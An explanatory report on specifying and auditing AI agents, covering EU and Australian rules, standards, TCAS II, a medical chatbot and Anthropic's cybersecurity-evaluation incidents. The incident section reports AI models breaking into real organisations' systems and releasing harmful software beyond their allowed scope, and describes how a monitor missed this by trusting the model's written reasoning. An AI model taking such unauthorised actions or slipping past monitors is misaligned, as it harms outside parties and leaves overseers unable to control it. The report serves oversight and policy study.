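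Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to supply instructions that help the organisation using the system interpret its output and, where relevant, its logs. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A specification could show them which actions they can still reverse in each state, but the Act lets the provider choose the method.

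The European Commission's AI Office can order companies it supervises to give it access to their AI systems, explain them, and keep relevant data and documents. With some exceptions, it supervises AI systems built by the same company or group that developed the underlying general-purpose model. A company with a checkable specification could respond to an order for an explanation by replaying the disputed case, but this would explain only the harness's decisions.

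The European Union's amended Act also includes agentic AI in a list of codes for the technologies that an assessment body is competent to assess. The code doesn't specify how providers should document an agent.

### Standards and the Singapore principles

Companies that follow an official European standard are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Until such standards are available, each provider has to decide how much logging gives an "appropriate" level of traceability. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC address the logging of events in AI systems in ISO/IEC 24970, but it does not cover which actions a system may take.

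IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard for autonomous systems, defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for different groups, including users and accident investigators. At level 3, users can ask the system to explain what it has just done, and at level 4 they can also ask what it would do in a given situation. The calculation described earlier for the blocked $180 refund could answer both questions about the harness. The levels concern the explanations people can get, so designers may use other methods to produce them.

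AI safety experts from companies, universities and governments discussed how to manage agents at a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. The resulting list of ten principles, which has no legal force, includes auditability, least privilege and human oversight. The meeting's research agenda treats specification and verification as needing more work.

### Australia's guidance on agents

Australia comes closest to requiring a specification. In June 2026, its government published the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*. The agency calls the addendum best-practice guidance but expects government bodies that use agents to apply it, and the addendum lists some criteria under the words "Agencies must".

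One of the Digital Transformation Agency's criteria covers decision points. It includes identifying all of an agent's conditional branches, listing all its rules, and building safeguards into the decision logic so that the agent can't bypass approvals. Each decision point should also have an escalation procedure, human review and material for auditors. The refund table with its entries would cover most of this.

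For an agent that plans its own work, a government body could list the rules for each tool instead of listing every branch. The criterion doesn't require a notation that a program can check, so a written procedure might also be enough.

The Digital Transformation Agency also suggests human approval before sensitive actions such as payments. It wants "auditable reasoning logs" for oversight more generally. These logs should be separate from the record of rules and decisions, because the reasons a model generates may be wrong.

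### A proposal to declare intent before each action

In *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, Sato (2026) proposes that agents state their reasons before they act. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards. Sato intends it to become a standard. The version dated 30 June 2026 expires on 30 December 2026.

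The proposal depends on a specification. Sato assumes that each object an agent works on has a state and that an enforcement program knows which changes of state to permit. For the second attempt at the $180 refund, the process would run as follows:

1. The agent declares the action, its goal, its reasons, its confidence from 0 to 1, and how urgently a person should be consulted. Because the harness blocked the first attempt, the agent also has to state what has changed, namely that a manager has approved $180.
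2. The enforcement program signs the declaration and logs it, and only then checks whether it may permit the action.
3. If it refuses, it returns the reason and a list of alternatives. If it agrees, the action runs.
4. The program compares the action that ran with the declared one and reports any mismatch.

Signing the declaration first prevents anyone from inventing a reason after a bad outcome. The declared reason could still be false, and Sato acknowledges that a compromised agent could misstate its reasoning. Step 4 compares only the actions. If a customer's threat had influenced the agent but the agent declared that it was following the shop's rules, the two actions would match and the program would report nothing.

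Sato also presents these declarations as the technical means of satisfying Article 12 of the AI Act. Article 12 requires logs of relevant events but does not mention an agent's goals, reasons or confidence. A provider could therefore comply without these declarations, and making them would not guarantee compliance.

### How the requirements compare

The table separates a duty to specify permitted actions from a duty to keep records.

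| Document | Status | States and permitted actions | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | law for high-risk systems from 2027 or 2028 | method open | technical documentation |
| AI Act, Article 12 | same | not required | event logs required |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | same | method open | instructions must cover logs where relevant |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | standard, not a law | not required | main subject |
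| IEEE 7001 | voluntary standard | method open | depends on the group and level |
| Singapore principles | no legal force | method open | auditability is one of ten principles |
| Australian addendum | guidance for government bodies | rules and branches expected, format open | audit material at each decision point |
| Sato's draft | proposal | required | required, with stated reasons |
| Auditability Card | proposal | not required | disclosure of what the log covers |

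### Whether the law should require specifications

A log can show that an agent paid $180, but an auditor also needs a rule to judge the payment against. If the company writes the rule after a complaint, it can choose one that the payment satisfies. Requiring the company to specify permitted actions in advance and keep dated versions of the specification would prevent this.

The amount of work depends on how many actions the duty covers. Checking Soteria's formulas took only hours because they were based on written policies. A company may first have to settle disagreements about its rules, and then update the specification whenever a tool or policy changes. The European Union postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems partly because compliance was more burdensome than expected, so a demanding new duty would probably meet resistance.

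Companies also have reasons to keep their rules secret. If the shop published its table, customers would learn that refunds of up to $100 need no approval, and some might make false claims for $99. Sato has a similar concern about refusals and forbids giving agents guidance that reveals thresholds an attacker could use. A company could give its specification to a regulator in confidence. The amended AI Act already protects business secrets when companies under investigation see the AI Office's files. But a customer whose refund fails needs to know enough of the rule to challenge the decision.

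A specification needs little personal data, but logs can contain a great deal. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with laws that limit data collection. They suggest recording selectively, redacting entries or storing hashes, but they haven't established which methods keep enough evidence for an audit. A specification can help because it identifies the fields that each rule needs. For the refund rule, the shop could keep the order, the amounts and the approval, and delete the rest of the conversation. However, an investigator looking into a harm that no rule anticipated might need what the shop deleted.

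A company could also comply only on paper, for example by submitting a table that permits every tool in every state. Official approval wouldn't reliably prevent this, since people in the experiments described earlier often approved specifications that allowed bad outcomes. Another company might submit a strict table and run a looser one. Inspectors could detect that by replaying a sample of logged decisions against the submitted table and by trying forbidden calls in a test environment. They would still have to judge whether the submitted rules were strict enough.

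A general duty to write formal specifications for agents seems premature while the standards are late and many harms depend on the meaning of text. A duty limited to actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions, is easier to justify. The rules for these actions usually depend on a few facts, and a mistake can do harm that far outweighs the effort of writing the rule. The law could require rules that a program can check and let the company choose the notation.

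## Reports from deployed systems

In deployed systems, people who know the subject must be able to read the specification, and its recorded state must match the actual situation. Aviation engineers worked on making specifications readable decades before language models existed. Some recent security tests went wrong because of one false entry in the recorded state.

### An aircraft system that pilots could review

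TCAS II warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend to avoid a collision. Its official standard, which dates from 1983, combined English with pseudocode and had needed six extensive revisions by 1992. The standard described the system's design but lacked proper requirements, so the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found it hard to certify equipment.

In 1990, a committee from industry and government began writing the requirements in English. In a parallel experiment, Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues specified the same system as a state machine (*Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems*, 1992). The committee adopted the state-machine version as the official requirements and abandoned its English one.

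FAA staff, manufacturers, airline representatives and pilots reviewed the TCAS II model as it was developed, and most were not computer scientists. TCAS experts who knew little or nothing about software could read the model and find errors in it. One reason is that the model described only what TCAS II should do, given the state of its own aircraft, the other aircraft nearby and the ground radar stations, and left out the software's internal design. A pilot could therefore compare each rule with a situation in the air.

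The notation also helped. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* gives the condition for classing another aircraft as "other traffic", a category for aircraft that need less attention. With single letters in place of the original names, it reads:

(*L* ∧ ¬*B*) ∨ (*L* ∧ ¬*R*) ∨ (*L* ∧ *B* ∧ *R* ∧ ¬*N* ∧ ¬*T*) ∨ *G*

The same condition can be written as an AND/OR table, a format that *Making Formal Methods Practical*, by Zimmerman, Rodriguez and colleagues, explains. The condition holds if every entry in at least one column matches the facts. An asterisk means the fact doesn't matter.

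| Fact | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *L*: altitude reports lost | true | true | true | * |
| *B*: bearing valid | false | * | true | * |
| *R*: range valid | * | false | true | * |
| *N*: meets the test for nearby traffic | * | * | false | * |
| *T*: meets the test for a potential threat | * | * | false | * |
| *G*: other aircraft on the ground | * | * | * | true |

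A reviewer can check, one column at a time, whether TCAS II should treat an aircraft matching that column as other traffic. The refund rules would fit the same format.

Leveson and colleagues also wanted the specification to state what the software assumes about its environment. TCAS II receives a measured altitude, which may differ from the true one, and a pilot may respond late or ignore the advice. They therefore treated eliminating near misses as a goal rather than a requirement, which no software could guarantee to meet.

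Reviewers found errors but may not have found most of them, so this case doesn't contradict the experiments in which people approved faulty specifications. The committee also never finished its English version, so nobody could test which document reviewers understood better.

Zimmerman and colleagues later tried an improved notation on a flight control system similar to the MD-11 airliner's, as a realistic exercise rather than a deployment. Aerospace students who had never written a formal specification built the model in about eight person-months, after reading one paper and a simple example. They found small parts easy to read, but keeping an accurate picture of the whole system in mind was very hard, if not impossible. It was often difficult to work out what a proposed change would affect. Naming conditions that came up repeatedly helped, and the team concluded that very complex models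 almost require it.

### A medical assistant with six states

The clinical assistant in *CLARITY* asks patients about their symptoms and suggests which kind of specialist to see. A finite-state machine controls the conversation. The assistant's Russian developers deployed it on a nationwide telehealth platform, where patients could ask for a human specialist at any time.

| State | What happens |
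|---|---|
| Initialization | greets the patient and asks for the main complaint |
| Information collection | asks about symptoms and medical history |
| Diagnostic hypothesis and routing | suggests possible conditions and specialists |
| Moderation | handles unsafe topics |
| Emergency | follows a fixed procedure for urgent cases |
| Free dialogue | answers other questions |

The program changes state when all of a transition's conditions hold, and goes to a default state when no transition applies. The formal definition doesn't specify which transition the program takes if two apply at once, such as when a message qualifies for both Emergency and Free dialogue. The developers store the machine as a graph, which lets them build tools to find these conflicts and states that can't be reached.

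Many of the conditions depend on classifiers, including one that detects emergencies. The developers tested this detector on 682 conversations that three doctors had each labelled. It detected 49 percent of the emergencies, and 72 percent of its alerts were correct. The developers estimate that about 7 percent of conversations involve an emergency, so the detector would miss about 36 of the 70 emergencies expected in 1,000 conversations.

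Each alert goes to an on-call doctor and may send out an ambulance, so clinical managers chose a threshold that kept false alarms below 2 percent of non-urgent conversations, which partly explains the low detection rate. Every patient also sees a separate questionnaire about warning signs, which is meant to catch missed cases. In live use, the system classed 7.4 percent of cases as urgent. At the test's error rates, the detector alone would flag only about 5 percent, so either the live cases differed from the test cases or something else, such as the questionnaire, added to the total.

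The developers tested CLARITY's choice of specialist on 360 conversations. In half of them, two doctors acted out a case, and in the other half, an actor described symptoms to CLARITY. Seven medical experts then named suitable specialists. CLARITY's first choice matched an expert's first choice 77 percent of the time. When CLARITY and the expert each named three specialists, at least one appeared on both lists 96 percent of the time. The second measure is generous because a patient who books CLARITY's first suggestion may still see the wrong doctor. The developers conclude that CLARITY outperforms people at this task, but they report no comparable score for doctors.

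In the larger of two trials, 54.7 percent of the 55,856 conversations ended with possible diagnoses and a referral. In the smaller trial, 18.2 percent of patients who gave feedback found the consultation fully useful and 54.5 percent found it partly useful, while 31 percent wanted more questions. The developers didn't follow patients' health afterwards. They also didn't test a version without the state machine, so its contribution to these results is unknown.

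### Unchecked input in public agent code

To find evidence about agents in general, Nian and colleagues used a scan of six well-known open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. Agent Audit, a program that searches code for security weaknesses without running it, reported 617 findings and rated 269 of them critical. In 64 percent of the findings, a tool function accepted input from the language model without checking it.

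If the shop's verify_order tool inserted the model's output directly into a database command, a malicious "order number" could change other records while the log showed one ordinary call to verify_order. Because of such links between security and logging, Nian and colleagues argue that a system with basic security faults is unlikely to produce trustworthy audit records.

The evidence is indirect because the scan didn't examine any audit records. Whether a project checks its inputs doesn't determine whether it logs them. Companies that use the code may also add their own checks and logs, so the scan can't show whether they meet a legal duty to keep records.

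Nian and colleagues call the result a conservative lower bound on the problem. The count may not be a lower bound, because each finding is only a warning, and just 134 of the 617 were in the scanner's highest confidence group. The total also depends on how much code each project contains. The scan is better evidence that unchecked tool input is common in these six projects than that their users couldn't conduct an audit.

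### Security tests connected to the internet

To test how well its Claude models can attack computers, Anthropic has them search for hidden information on practice machines. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which these tests reached real organisations. The models were working on exercises built by a partner company, and their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In seven runs, which lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, models gained unauthorised access to real systems. In the most serious run, Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

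Anthropic's earlier report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributes the error to a misunderstanding with the partner. Neither company noticed the open connection until Anthropic reviewed its records in July. Anthropic did not find the earliest incident, which dated from January, until August.

Here, "no internet access" was a statement in the instructions that nobody had confirmed, whereas in a specification it would be a fact about the state.

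### What an explicit check could have changed

Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it asks partners to verify isolation before every test of this kind. A program could have checked this by trying to reach an outside address before each run and refusing to start the run if it connected.

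Such a check has to cover every machine. In one incident, a research model reached the internet through the practice machines, so a check from the model's own machine might have found nothing wrong. A check at the start can also miss later changes. The model began to look elsewhere only after its practice machine shut down automatically at 24 hours.

An agent whose task has become impossible also needs a permitted way to stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice machine unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times and eventually broke into another organisation's system. Anthropic later reran the model from the point where the practice machine became unreachable, with a command for ending a broken exercise, and the model stopped within four steps in every rerun.

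In other reruns, Anthropic tested whether correct information would have been enough to stop the models. It edited the records at chosen points and let the same model continue.

| Model | What Anthropic added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | stronger signs that the systems were real | no significant change in its actions |
| Claude Mythos 5 | a plain statement that a system was on the public internet | never released the software by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns |
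| Research model | a statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | stopped in all reruns, compared with 5.5% without the statement |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | evidence that the company was real | acted against the company in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% without the evidence |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | a notice on the company's system forbidding access | acted in 23%, mostly by only reading data |
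| Claude Opus 4.7 | an instruction from the operator forbidding access | acted in none |

Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, partly because the company's name was almost the same as the fictional target's. A check confirming that the system was real would therefore have changed little. The model lacked information about whether it had permission. A list of permitted systems could have supplied this, provided the list used exact addresses and a program outside the model enforced it.

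Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to use only the systems named in its task, but without enforcement, the reminder lost much of its effect as the model kept working. The model stopped immediately in 90 percent of reruns when the reminder was the latest thing it had read, and in only 40 percent when it had taken three more steps since.

Anthropic now also recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The latter is an assumption about the environment, like those in the contracts described earlier, and becomes false if a configuration error gives the agent access. The instruction not to access the internet applies either way.

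These percentages are rough estimates of what would have happened in the original tests, because the reruns kept the models' earlier harmful steps, other models simulated some of the tool results, and language models did much of the scoring.

A monitor can make the same mistake as the agent if it relies on the agent's account of the state. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 record, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. But for the research model, the monitor detected the problem only because the model had written about the harm. Monitors should therefore be able to raise an alarm based on what an agent writes, but never cancel one on that basis.

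### Selection, comparisons and self-reporting

Organisations choose which cases to publish, and a company whose experts couldn't read its specification has little reason to write a paper about it. Published successes therefore can't show how often such projects succeed. Searches for failures are selective too. After OpenAI disclosed an incident, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases and found three. It later searched about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious as the four it knew about. Both searches looked for internet access, so they could have missed other false assumptions, such as the assumption that a "test" database held no real customer data.

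A single case can also mislead when there is nothing to compare it with. In July, Anthropic cited the research model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models. In later reruns from the point of that decision, the model stopped only 5.5 percent of the time, so the original decision may have been lucky. The four models also faced different situations, so ranking them from the incidents alone is unreliable.

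The people who report a case often built the system or work for the company responsible. They know details that outsiders can't see, but they have a stake in the conclusion. For example, Leveson and colleagues evaluated their own notation, and several of CLARITY's authors work for the Sber group, which also supported the project.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September, it revised that conclusion and said it should not have relied on those statements alone. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence separately, judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only 1 percent of its actions.

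Outside reviewers can correct a company's account only if they see more than the account itself. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a different Anthropic document for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. For the four incidents, Anthropic has agreed to give METR much wider access, including to other test records and to employees, who may share confidential information.
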